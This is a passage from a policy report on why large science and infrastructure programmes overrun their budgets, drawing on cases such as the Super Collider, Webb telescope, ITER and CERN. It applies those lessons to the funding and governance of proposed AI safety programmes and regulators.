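At least one estimate was higher than Webb's. NASA's *Project Apollo*, a memoir by the agency's former general manager Robert Seamans, describes a cabinet meeting in December 1960 at which President Eisenhower's science adviser put the cost of a Moon landing at $26 billion to $38 billion. Eisenhower then asked what the best space programme for $1 billion would be. Apollo's final cost almost exactly matched the low end of the adviser's range.

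The final cost is also disputed. The Congressional Research Service uses $19.4 billion, which is below Webb's $20 billion estimate. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt the total from NASA's yearly budget submissions and showed that that figure leaves out the space centres, the tracking network and the salaries of government staff. He found $20.6 billion of direct costs and $5.2 billion of indirect costs, a total of about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. If Webb's estimate covered only spacecraft, rockets and flights, it was about 3% too low.

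### How the collider's price doubled

Physicists wanted the Superconducting Super Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. The Department of Energy's cost estimate rose to $8.25 billion in January 1991, largely because scientists recommended design changes to make sure the collider would work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cost of Super Collider Climbs*. The department also chose a new site in Texas over one beside Fermilab, an existing accelerator laboratory in Illinois. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, estimates that building at a new site added about $2 billion, while the department's own estimates of the extra cost ranged from $495 million to just over $1 billion.

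The rest of the increase came from two sources, which Rezendes (1993) described to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. First, the $8.25 billion estimate left out about $1.2 billion of known costs. The largest omission was $543 million for detectors, the instruments that record the collisions, and the machine would have been useless without them. The department said it had always left such items out of its accelerator estimates.

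Second, the White House proposed to spend less each year and finish three years later, which would add at least $1.6 billion to the cost. A slower schedule costs more because a project has to pay for managers, buildings and security guards for as long as it lasts. Suppose $2 billion of construction remains and overheads are $200 million a year. With a budget of $600 million a year, $400 million goes on construction, so the project takes five years and costs $3 billion. With $400 million a year, $200 million goes on construction, so it takes ten years and costs $4 billion. With $200 million a year, overheads take the whole budget and the project never finishes. The collider's laboratory calculated for the auditors that a cap of $650 million a year would add 18 months and $570 million. At $550 million a year, overheads and inflation would eventually use up the whole budget and the collider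 would never be finished.

By June 1993 the contractor had more than 80% of the work still to do and had identified another $600 million of likely cost increases, which would have used up most of the contingency fund. Its cost-tracking system had produced its first monthly report only six months before, and the figures were not yet accurate. Congress cancelled the Super Collider that October, after spending about $2 billion. Closing it down would cost a further $568 million, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994), excluding the $539 million that Texas wanted back.

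The Congressional Research Service studied 30 big science projects in 1994 and found that the estimated cost of every cancelled project had risen substantially before cancellation, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1994). It also found that Congress, some of whose members had complained about rising costs, caused many of the overruns by providing less money than the schedule required.

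### The telescope's missing reserve

NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010) blamed the telescope's cost overrun on budgeting and management. The telescope needed several new technologies, but the independent panel, which examined the project at a senator's request, called the technical work commendable.

When NASA committed to a price for the James Webb Space Telescope in July 2008, the budget was not based on an up-to-date estimate of each piece of work, and it left out problems the managers already knew about. NASA added a reserve for surprises, but calculated it as a percentage of a total that was too low and scheduled most of it for later years. In the two most expensive years the reserve was less than 20%, although the NASA centre running the project required 25% every year. Without spare money, managers stayed within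 each year's budget by postponing work. An independent review panel found that a postponed task typically cost two to three times as much, because other teams had to wait for it or work around it.

The James Webb Space Telescope project rated its own costs "red", the worst grade, in seven of the nine quarters after approval. Senior officials took the ratings as a sign of careless spending by the contractor and asked Congress for small additions, which never corrected the original estimate. A review panel expected a final cost of about $6.5 billion. NASA adopted a budget of $8.8 billion in 2011, and the estimate had reached $9.7 billion by May 2021, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), which also cites technical difficulties and poor workmanship. The panel's diagnosis of a faulty original estimate therefore explains the early growth better than the later growth. The telescope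 launched in December 2021, 90 months late.

### Why the genome project came in under its plan

In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council recommended spending about $200 million a year for 15 years, or about $3 billion in total, to map and read the human genome. The project started in 1990 and finished in April 2003, two years early. Its official cost is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, though the research organisation Battelle counted about $3.8 billion without adjusting for inflation.

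When the Human Genome Project began, reading one letter of DNA cost roughly $2 to $5, so reading all 3 billion would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, several times the whole budget. The planners bet that the price would fall, so they spent the early years on rough maps of the genome and better methods, and left most of the reading until late in the project. By November 2002 the cost was under 9 cents a letter, or about $270 million for the whole genome. Competition from Celera, a private company that announced a rival effort in 1998, pushed the public laboratories to move faster.

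The genome project's goal was also easier to adjust than a Moon landing. The finished sequence covered about 92% of the genome, because scientists could not read the most repetitive stretches with the methods of the time. They completed those stretches only in 2022. The collider's designers could not reduce their goal in the same way, because the machine needed a complete ring to work.

### Overruns across thousands of projects

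Five famous programmes are a poor sample. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of project planning, has the largest collection of results. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. His later database covers more than 16,000 projects, and only about 8.5% met both their budget and schedule. The table gives some of the averages he published in 2023.

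| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Buildings | 62% |
| Aerospace | 60% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Average overruns don't show how bad the worst cases are. Most information technology projects overrun modestly, but about 18% overrun by more than half, and the average overrun in that group is 447%. The project types at the bottom of the table mostly repeat one small unit many times, so builders learn from each copy, whereas a nuclear plant is closer to a one-off.

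Flyvbjerg attributes low estimates to optimism and strategic understatement. Optimistic planners picture the project going well and forget how often similar ones did not. Sponsors who understate strategically quote a low price because an honest one would lose the competition for money. He argues that plain error would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and that forecasters would have learned from it over 70 years.

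Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction in Australia, criticised this account in 2018. They object that a pattern in the numbers can't prove that anybody lied, and that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from too early a point. A project often changes between a government's decision and the signing of contracts, with extra stations, longer tunnels or stricter safety rules, so the final cost is for a different project from the one first estimated. When Love and colleagues measured 276 Australian projects from the contract onwards, the average overrun was about 12%.

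Both measurements can be right about the same project. Suppose a minister approves a hospital at £100 million, the contract is for £130 million and the final cost is £146 million. The overrun is 46% from the decision and 12% from the contract. A legislature choosing a budget should care about the 46%, because it votes at the start. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are more convincing about motives, at least for the collider and the telescope. Their costs rose because of omitted items, postponed work and design changes, which can happen whether the original estimates were honest or deceitful.

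### Correcting an estimate with past results

Reference class forecasting replaces the question "what will this project cost?" with "how did projects like this one turn out?" It has four steps.

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. List how far each exceeded its estimate, from the smallest overrun to the largest.
3. Decide what chance of overrunning is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the new estimate. This addition is the uplift.

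Before Congress committed itself to the Superconducting Super Collider, Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compared the costs of the four accelerators that the Department of Energy had built in the 1980s with their estimates. Two came in at or near their estimates, one overran by 64% and one by 122%, for an average overrun of 46%. The department claimed that its estimate for the collider was accurate to within 10%.

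| Uplift | 1988 dollars | Money of the day |
|---|---|---|
| None (the department's estimate) | $4.4bn | $5.3bn |
| 46%, the average | $6.4bn | $7.7bn |
| 64%, which covers three of the four | $7.2bn | $8.7bn |
| 122%, which covers all four | $9.8bn | $11.8bn |

The last column applies the same uplifts to the department's $5.3 billion estimate and assumes no schedule slip. Congress could have seen from the average uplift that the price was too low, but the adjusted figure is still more than $3 billion below the auditors' 1993 forecast, and only the uplift from the worst past result comes close to it.

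Four projects are too few to show how badly a project can go. Webre's class also included only machines that the department had finished. The department had abandoned a fifth machine, the Isabelle accelerator in New York state, because of technical problems, so one in five recent accelerators had produced nothing. The collider ended up producing nothing as well. A reference class should include cancelled projects, even though they have no final cost.

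Supporters of the collider said it was different because its research was more advanced than that of its predecessors. Sponsors nearly always say this, and sometimes they are right. But the collider also had far more components than any earlier accelerator, which was a reason to expect a larger overrun. Choosing which past projects to compare against is therefore the method's weak point, and an analyst who can't decide between two classes of project should show the result for both.

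The acceptable chance of an overrun depends on who is paying. A department with one large project, which would have to cut other services to cover an overrun, has reason to budget for all but the worst fifth of outcomes. A finance ministry with hundreds of projects can use savings on some to cover overruns on others, so it needs to budget for only roughly the average overrun on each. The average is usually well above the median because a few projects have very large overruns. For the accelerators, the median overrun was about 32% and the average was 46%.

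### Official uplifts

HM Treasury added an allowance for cost overruns to its appraisal rules in 2003, after the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects. For each type of project, it publishes a range of percentages to add to the cost estimate. Analysts are supposed to start at the top of the range and move down only as they show that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns.

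| Type of project | Uplift to capital cost |
|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% to 24% |
| Unusual buildings | 4% to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% to 44% |
| Unusual civil engineering | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 200% |

A high-containment laboratory estimated at £100 million would count as an unusual building, so its first business case should allow £151 million. If most of the money were for equipment that nobody had built before, the allowance could reach £300 million. The range for such equipment is reasonably wide given how little is known about its final cost, but it also gives a department plenty of room to argue for a smaller allowance.

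Britain's transport department asked Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI how much to add to cost estimates to limit the risk of an overrun to a chosen level. For rail projects, their 2004 tables give 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, 57% to cut the chance of an overrun to one in five, and 68% to cut it to one in ten.

NASA also sets budgets by probability, but it gets the probability from the project itself. Estimators list the tasks, give each a range of costs and durations, and simulate the project thousands of times. NASA's policy is to fund most projects at a 70% confidence level. Under the current form of the rule, described in NASA (2012), this is the chance of meeting both the cost and the schedule, which is harder than meeting either one alone. If each had an 80% chance and the two were independent, the chance of meeting both would be 64%.

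A simulation of this kind can include only the risks that somebody has listed. In 2008, NASA's managers believed that the Webb telescope had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. The 2010 panel concluded that it had no chance, because the list of work was incomplete. The panel thought 80% confidence would suit such a difficult project better, but applying a stricter percentage to the same list would have helped very little. Past results include surprises that nobody listed, so they are a useful check on NASA's method. In 2004, the Congressional Budget Office's *A Budgetary Analysis of NASA's New Vision for Space Exploration* used the cost growth of earlier missions to reprice the agency's plan to return people to the Moon.

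### Which risk programmes behave like construction projects

First estimates should be raised substantially when spending on risk buys something large and specialised, such as NASA's asteroid-hunting telescope, a vaccine factory, a flood barrier or a high-containment laboratory. The clearest warning is the US programme to destroy its chemical weapons. In 1985 the Army expected the work to cost about $1.7 billion and finish in 1994. Residents near the storage sites objected to burning nerve agent, safety rules tightened, and the Army had to develop other methods for some sites. The work ended in July 2023 and cost more than $35 billion. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase.

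A testing office is different because it spends most of its money on staff and computing power. CAISI can't overrun its $10 million as the collider overran its budget, since it stops hiring when the money runs out. If a specialist's full cost rises by 20%, the same money pays for about 24 people instead of 29. The risk is that the office does less than Congress expected, and adding 50% for optimism bias would only give it a larger budget. A better correction is to estimate how many tests the office can finish for the money and compare that with its record in earlier years. Research grants are similar, because each is for a fixed sum and the uncertainty is about what the researchers will find.

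Many programmes combine both types. In Britain's National AI Biosecurity Initiative, the laboratory estimate would need a construction uplift for any new building and special equipment, but not for scientists' pay. The estimate for developing the initiative's drugs and vaccines needs another correction, because most candidates fail and the cost of one success has to include the failures.

The genome project is the best model for programmes that buy the same thing repeatedly while its price falls. The pathogen-detection network in Shulman and Thornley's package is such a programme, since much of its money would presumably pay for reading DNA. A government could start with a small network, fund the development of cheaper methods, and expand once the price dropped. But the country would be less well protected until then, so the government would have to weigh the saving against the chance that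 a pandemic starts before the full network is running.

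## Who controls the money once it is committed

Raising a budget to reflect past overruns protects it only until the work begins. After that, the cost depends on who can change the design, move money between tasks or end the programme. A government can give one person authority or share it among partners, take contributions in cash or in equipment, promise money for one year or for many, and say in advance who may stop the work. The table compares these choices in three programmes. ITER is an international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

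| | Manhattan Project | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One general, under a small committee | A council of seven members, with a separate agency for each | A council with one vote per state, and one director-general |
| Form of payment | Cash | Mostly parts | Mostly cash |
| Length of commitment | Yearly sums, hidden in the war budget | Each member's own budget cycle | Yearly contributions within a plan covering several years |
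| Who can stop it | The president and the Secretary of War | No single member | The council |

### ITER's seven partners

ITER is being built in France to show that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, can work as a source of energy. The European Union, as host, covers 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover 9.1% each. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they contribute mostly components, systems and buildings rather than money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts and delivers them to France, according to EU Monitor. The central ITER Organization assembles the parts, and a council of all seven members, which meets twice a year, has overall authority.

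Paying in parts instead of cash lets each country spend its share in its own factories, but it separates the people who make a decision from those who bear its cost. Suppose one member can save €20 million by changing the shape of a joint, but the change forces the others to redo €50 million of work. The project loses €30 million, yet the member's agency has an incentive to ask for the change. A central manager who bought all the parts with cash would refuse it. At ITER, the question could go back and forth among the central staff, the agencies and their suppliers. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* puts the cost of such exchanges in the tens of millions of euros.

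The way the members filled the senior jobs made this worse. Each member had a deputy director-general who ran a large department and also officially represented that member. Japan got to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and the partners let it name the second, Osamu Motojima, as well. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. The council's chairman, Robert Iotti, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but didn't always resist the political pressure.

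In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, assessed ITER's management and warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The team made 11 recommendations, including a faster search for a new director-general, and told the council to act like a board of directors. ITER also had no valid baseline, the agreed plan of scope, schedule and cost used to measure progress. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems two years earlier. In February 2014 the council approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to Fusion Power Associates, and in March 2015 it appointed a new director-general, Bernard Bigot. He set up a board with the heads of the seven agencies to settle disputes quickly, according to American Security Project's *The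 ITER Council Convened on France in June*.

The reforms did not change the payment system, so it remained hard to say what ITER cost. Members value the parts they supply in "ITER units of account", a virtual currency, and each works out the real cost in its own money. In 2014 the US Department of Energy's estimates for its 9.1% share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. If every member's costs had been as high relative to its share, the whole machine would have cost $43 billion to $71 billion. Official totals were far lower. According to Scientific American, the 2006 plan was for the machine to start in 2016 at a cost of €5 billion, and the official estimate later passed €20 billion, without adjusting for inflation.

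Despite Bigot's reforms, the project also missed its next schedule, which set first plasma for 2025. Managers warned of the delay in 2020. In early 2022 the French nuclear safety authority halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reports that engineers also found defective welds on cooling pipes and misaligned surfaces where sections of the vacuum vessel had to join. Some of these faults could have occurred under any form of management. But Europe and South Korea were each making some of the nine sections, so every misalignment involved more than one supplier.

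In July 2024 Pietro Barabaschi, Bigot's successor, presented a new schedule, which he compared with the old one in *The ITER Project* (2024).

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, with 27 months of research |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large-scale fusion | 2035 | 2039 |

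ITER's most important date slipped by four years. Headlines about a delay of nearly a decade referred to the test originally planned for 2025, which had little scientific value. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that Barabaschi put the extra cost at €5 billion. He gave no new total because so much of the funding comes as parts.

Progress since then has been good. In November 2025 the council reported that two standard indices had been above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025 (ITER, 2025). One index divides the value of the work done by the value of the work planned by that date, and the other divides it by what the work cost. In June 2026 the council welcomed the French regulator's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel from a law on pressure equipment, which saves time and money (ITER, 2026). Crews installed the seventh of the nine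 tokamak modules on 25 and 26 November, about six months ahead of schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). However, this progress is relative to a plan that was only two years old, and crews still have to weld the modules into one sealed chamber. The article gives the cost as €22 billion, which probably leaves out some of the €5 billion.

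Yearly budgets and each member's limited power to stop the project added to ITER's difficulties. The White House asked Congress for $150 million for fiscal 2015, down from the $199 million Congress had provided the year before, and an Energy Department official justified the request by citing the lack of a schedule. The head of the American ITER office said the lower sum would delay the work further. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded it, threatened to cut all the money. She could have stopped the American contribution but not the project. Under the ITER treaty, members other than the host may withdraw after ten years, but a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs.

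In-kind payment also makes a partner hard to replace. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia keeps its role in ITER despite EU sanctions. The EU still relies on Russian technology there. Replacing a manufacturer of specialised magnets or heating equipment takes far longer than making up a missing cash payment, which another member can do within a year.

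### How CERN survived its cost crisis

CERN's member states pay cash in proportion to national income, under a treaty signed in 1953. Each has one vote on the council, which passes the budget by a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Germany, the largest contributor, has the same vote as Greece, but it has more influence in practice because the others can't easily make up the difference if it insists on paying less. In 1996, Germany pushed hardest to restrain spending, and the council cut CERN's budget by 900 million Swiss francs when it approved the Large Hadron Collider.

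In September 2001 CERN's managers revealed that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than its budget of 2.6 billion, a rise of about a third. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the causes. Magnets accounted for 330 million, including 150 million for unplanned prototypes. Outside contractors added 150 million, computing 120 million and a difficult excavation 70 million. The original budget had no contingency. CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, argued that the overrun on items in that budget was only 480 million, or 18%, and that CERN's general budget was supposed to absorb the rest. This didn't reassure CERN's member states. Ian Halliday, a British delegate, asked how the managers could have got so far without warning them.

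CERN asked for a 4% increase in contributions, and the council received the idea coolly. On a budget of roughly 1 billion francs a year, the increase would have raised 40 million a year and taken 21 years to cover the overrun. That December the council approved the contract for the magnets that had pushed the project over budget, and at the same meeting it ordered an external review, according to Physics World.

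In 2002 the review committee made about 20 recommendations and blamed the managers rather than the technical work. CERN had been leaving staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which distorted every choice between doing a job itself and hiring a contractor. It agreed to include them and to compare spending regularly with the work completed. *Recipe for LHC Success* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that CERN found money by cutting other research, moving engineers to the LHC and planning to switch off two older accelerators for at least a year from 2005. It also spread the payments until 2010. The European Investment Bank lent €300 million (CORDIS, *CERN to receive 300 million euro loan for development of Hadron Collider*), roughly half the overrun.

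The LHC started in 2008, three years late, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN could recover because one management controlled one site, had cash it could reallocate and had other programmes to cut. The cuts fell largely on physicists working on other projects and on research into future accelerators. ITER has only one machine, so it has no comparable programmes to cut. Congress had cancelled the American Super Collider in 1993 after a similar loss of confidence, but CERN's council disciplined the managers and kept the project.

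The same council now has to decide on a successor, the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel 91 kilometres long. In May 2026 it added the collider to Europe's strategy for particle physics, and final approval will come in 2028 at the earliest, according to in.gr's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον διάδοχο του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων* (2026). The first phase would cost 15 billion francs. Member states would pay half, private donors have promised €860 million, and CERN hopes for €3 billion from the EU. That leaves a gap of about 4 billion francs, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*. Germany supports the collider but objects to using the EU's long-term budget for it, and Britain wants to cut its particle physics programmes by 30%. An overrun of 18% to 33%, as in 2001, would add 2.7 billion to 4.9 billion francs, which could more than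 double the gap. Approving the collider in 2028 without a larger reserve would repeat the mistake of 1996.

### What Groves could do

Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Within days he approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site and secured the top priority rating for scarce materials. He answered to a small committee and the Secretary of War, and could hire or overrule almost anyone else. When security officers objected to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he wanted to run the Los Alamos laboratory, Groves ordered them to clear him.

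This authority was most useful when the plan failed. In mid-1944 physicists found that plutonium from the production reactors would explode too early in the gun-type bomb they had designed, with a tiny yield. Within weeks Oppenheimer, with Groves's support, reorganised the laboratory around a design that squeezed the plutonium with conventional explosives. The new design worked in its first test in July 1945. A change of that size at ITER would have needed agreement from seven governments whose factories were already making parts.

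Wartime secrecy made such authority possible by keeping Congress from questioning the spending. Companies also accepted unusual terms, such as DuPont's agreement to build the plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Success was also easy to judge, because a test could show whether the weapon exploded.

In the Manhattan Project, nobody outside the small group at the top could question whether the work should continue. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned because the original reason no longer held. The project went on, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. Having nobody outside with the power to stop the work is a serious defect in a programme meant to reduce danger, even if it saves time.

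### A "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI

People use both names for proposals with very different aims. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The government would bring the leading companies together to share plans in confidence, and would build secure data centres, cut off from the internet, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Hammond did not set a budget. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, but to win the race to artificial general intelligence. It recommended contracts lasting several years and gave no total. Under the test of purpose, Hammond's plan would mostly count as risk spending and the commission's would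 not.

The European proposals are just as mixed. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for very large AI computing centres. She compared the plan to a CERN for AI, though the centres would mainly help European companies and scientists train models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had published a more detailed design in January 2025. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for computing power, and concentrate on making general-purpose AI trustworthy. Countries would join in tiers, so that only a trusted inner group shared sensitive work. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter plan, in which a multinational consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

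The most serious difficulty with proposals for a central AI safety project is that nobody has a design to build. By the end of 1942 physicists had run a nuclear chain reaction in Chicago, and the remaining problems were mostly in engineering and materials. CERN's council knows what a collider must do, down to the energy of the beams. AI researchers have no agreed method for making a system safe and no test that would prove they had succeeded, so a large central project could pick one approach too early and spend billions on it. Defenders can answer that the Manhattan Project paid for several routes at once, but a government can do the same by giving grants to many research teams, without a single laboratory.

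Private companies also hold most of the computing power and employ most of the specialists. The Brussels proposal comes to about €11 billion a year, against roughly $300 billion a year of American AI investment in Lashkari's comparison. A public laboratory of that size could study powerful models but would struggle to match the companies that build them. It could ask those companies for access or credits, as Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has done, but then, as with ITER, a supplier would control a part the project could not replace. Hammond would require companies to use government facilities, which would solve the access problem only if a legislature passed the law.

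The money could also make AI more capable. Researchers often need a powerful model to study its failures, and a laboratory that trains one adds another competitor to the race. The consortium plan avoids this by banning everyone else from competing, but the United States and China would both have to accept the ban. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argued that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it or speed up their own work. Their argument is weaker against a project limited to safety, provided that foreign governments believe the limit is real.

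Neither model suits a subject that may need secrecy. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and keeps it out of military work, so a true CERN for AI could not hide a method for making models help with biological weapons. A secret project could hide the method, but it could also hide its own failures. The most defensible version of these ideas is a narrower one, in which governments pay cash for a shared computing centre where outside researchers test models, and leave the most dangerous tests to national offices such as AISI. A computing centre has a known design and a cost that engineers can estimate, and other scientists can use the machines if the research disappoints.

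### Releasing money in stages

Large proposals with uncertain results don't have to be all or nothing. A stage gate releases further money only if the programme meets stated conditions. Suppose a $1 billion programme has an even chance of producing $1.5 billion of benefits and otherwise produces nothing. A government that commits the whole sum expects to lose $250 million (0.5 × $1.5 billion − $1 billion). If a first stage costing $200 million shows whether the idea works, the government can spend the other $800 million only when it does. The expected result is then a gain of $150 million, because

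−$200m + 0.5 × ($1,500m − $800m) = $150m

The programme's technology is the same in both cases. The gain comes entirely from being able to stop.

For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $4.12 billion for the Department of Veterans Affairs to replace its electronic health records system, according to MeriTalk. The department would not get 25% of that, about $1.03 billion, until it sent Congress a report with updated lifetime costs, a schedule for every hospital and clinic, a certificate of service levels and details of any delayed care or harm to patients caused by the system. The programme had restarted in April 2026 after a pause of several years to fix its problems. In August the department raised the ceiling on its contract with Oracle Health, the supplier, from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion.

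Oracle's explanation shows how a project can change after approval. Connections to other systems rose from 57 to 164, and patient records from 8 million to 26.1 million. Completion moved from 2028 to 2031, which added three years of running costs. Oracle attributed about $6 billion of the increase to installing the system and $4 billion to keeping it running. The ceiling is a limit on orders, not the amount spent, and Oracle had an interest in blaming its customer for the growth. But if its figures are right, the department has been buying a much larger system than the original contract described.

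The proposed gate is weak because it opens when the department submits the report, whatever the report contains. The money would be released even if the schedule showed another three years of delay. The gate also does not apply to the decision that mattered most, the increase in the ceiling. A stronger gate would require an independent estimate before any such increase and name the service levels the system must reach. The Government Accountability Office, which already reviews the programme every quarter, could judge whether the programme had met these conditions.

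Gates also add costs. While Congress waits for a report, the department still pays its staff and contractors, and the Super Collider's managers found that slower funding made the same machine more expensive. A gate therefore works best between natural stages, such as a pilot and a national rollout. A pathogen-detection network could run in ten cities and expand only if it spotted known outbreaks earlier than doctors did. For a shared AI computing centre, a government could pay for the first cluster and release money for the second once outside teams were using most of the first and had reproduced some of one another's findings. CAISI, with $10 million a year, is too small for elaborate gates, because its few specialists would test fewer models if they had to write reports to release a quarter of their budget.

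### Early warning signs

A reader who had worked as a programme manager told Physics Today, in Heinrich, in *The future of ITER*, that ITER lacked the basics: clear specifications and budgets, control over changes, clear lines of authority, and a manager able to decide quickly. A legislature can check for most of these without understanding the science, and should ask questions if it finds any of the following:

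- Nobody can give the total cost in one currency, including staff and partners' contributions.
- The programme has no approved schedule, or managers won't give a date until a new one is ready.
- The budget has no reserve, or the funders cut it at the moment they approved the work.
- Partners choose senior managers by nationality, or those managers also represent the people who pay.
- One partner can change its part without paying for the changes this forces on others.
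- A second review finds the same faults as the first.
- Managers start new projects while the main one is short of money.
- Officials praise progress against a schedule that they have recently relaxed.
- The reason for starting the programme has gone, and nobody has decided again whether to continue.
- Money held back at a gate is released when a report arrives, whatever its findings.

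## How to divide the bill among taxpayers, companies and countries

A government that wants a technology made safer can do the work itself, charge companies for it, order companies to do it, or ask other countries to help pay. The right amount for a society to spend is therefore usually larger than the right public budget, and that budget can be larger than what taxpayers pay.

Suppose a country should spend $10 billion a year on AI safety. Companies would spend $2 billion of that anyway to protect their sales, and a law on testing and security would make them spend another $5 billion. The government would have to fund the remaining $3 billion. If it collected $1 billion of this in fees, taxpayers would pay $2 billion, a fifth of the total. A ministry that put Jones's whole share of GDP into its budget would be paying for work that companies ought to do, and some companies would cut their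 own safety work if the state did it for free.

A sensible starting point is to charge each cost to whoever causes it, so developers would pay to test their new models. General taxation is better suited to research that anybody can use and monitoring for new viruses, because neither has a single customer.

### Fees on the regulated

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil reactors, has had to recover most of its budget from the industry since 1990. In fiscal 2024, fees covered roughly 85% of its budget of about $944 million. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. They also pay a little over $300 an hour for NRC staff time, so a review that takes 100,000 hours costs the applicant more than $30 million. Under a 2019 law, taxpayers cover some costs, such as international work and preparing rules for new kinds of reactor, because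 existing plants don't cause them.

Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. In return, the FDA accepted review deadlines. It hired hundreds of reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors.

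Faster reviews could have let more unsafe drugs onto the market. The auditors found that 3.5% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 2000 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.1% of those approved in the previous eight years, a difference of roughly one drug. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. On this evidence, the fees probably did more good than harm, though the deadlines may have rushed some decisions.

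The damage from dependence is easier to see in work that the fees didn't cover. Until 2002 the law barred the FDA from spending them on monitoring drugs already on sale. The agency also had to keep up its own spending on reviews to collect the fees, so its other activities got a smaller share of the money. Every five years it negotiates fees and deadlines with the industry before Congress renews the law, which next expires in September 2027. The FDA would lose much of its review staff if the law lapsed, so it is in a weak position to refuse the industry's requests.

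Companies have less leverage over the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because Congress sets its budget, which then determines the fees they pay. Even so, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running past the end of 2001, the date by which it had wanted the plant inspected for cracks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The plant owed its yearly fee either way, so a regulator can favour its industry even when it has no financial reason to do so.

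If five large AI developers shared the $28 million requested for CAISI, each would pay only $5.6 million a year, about as much as one reactor pays the NRC. But with so few payers, the office could lose a fifth of its income if one merged or moved abroad. It would be safer for Congress to set the budget first and then divide it among the remaining companies.

New York will soon try something similar under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an AI oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will cover the office's running costs through pro rata assessments, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The department has wide powers to write and enforce the rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance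 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

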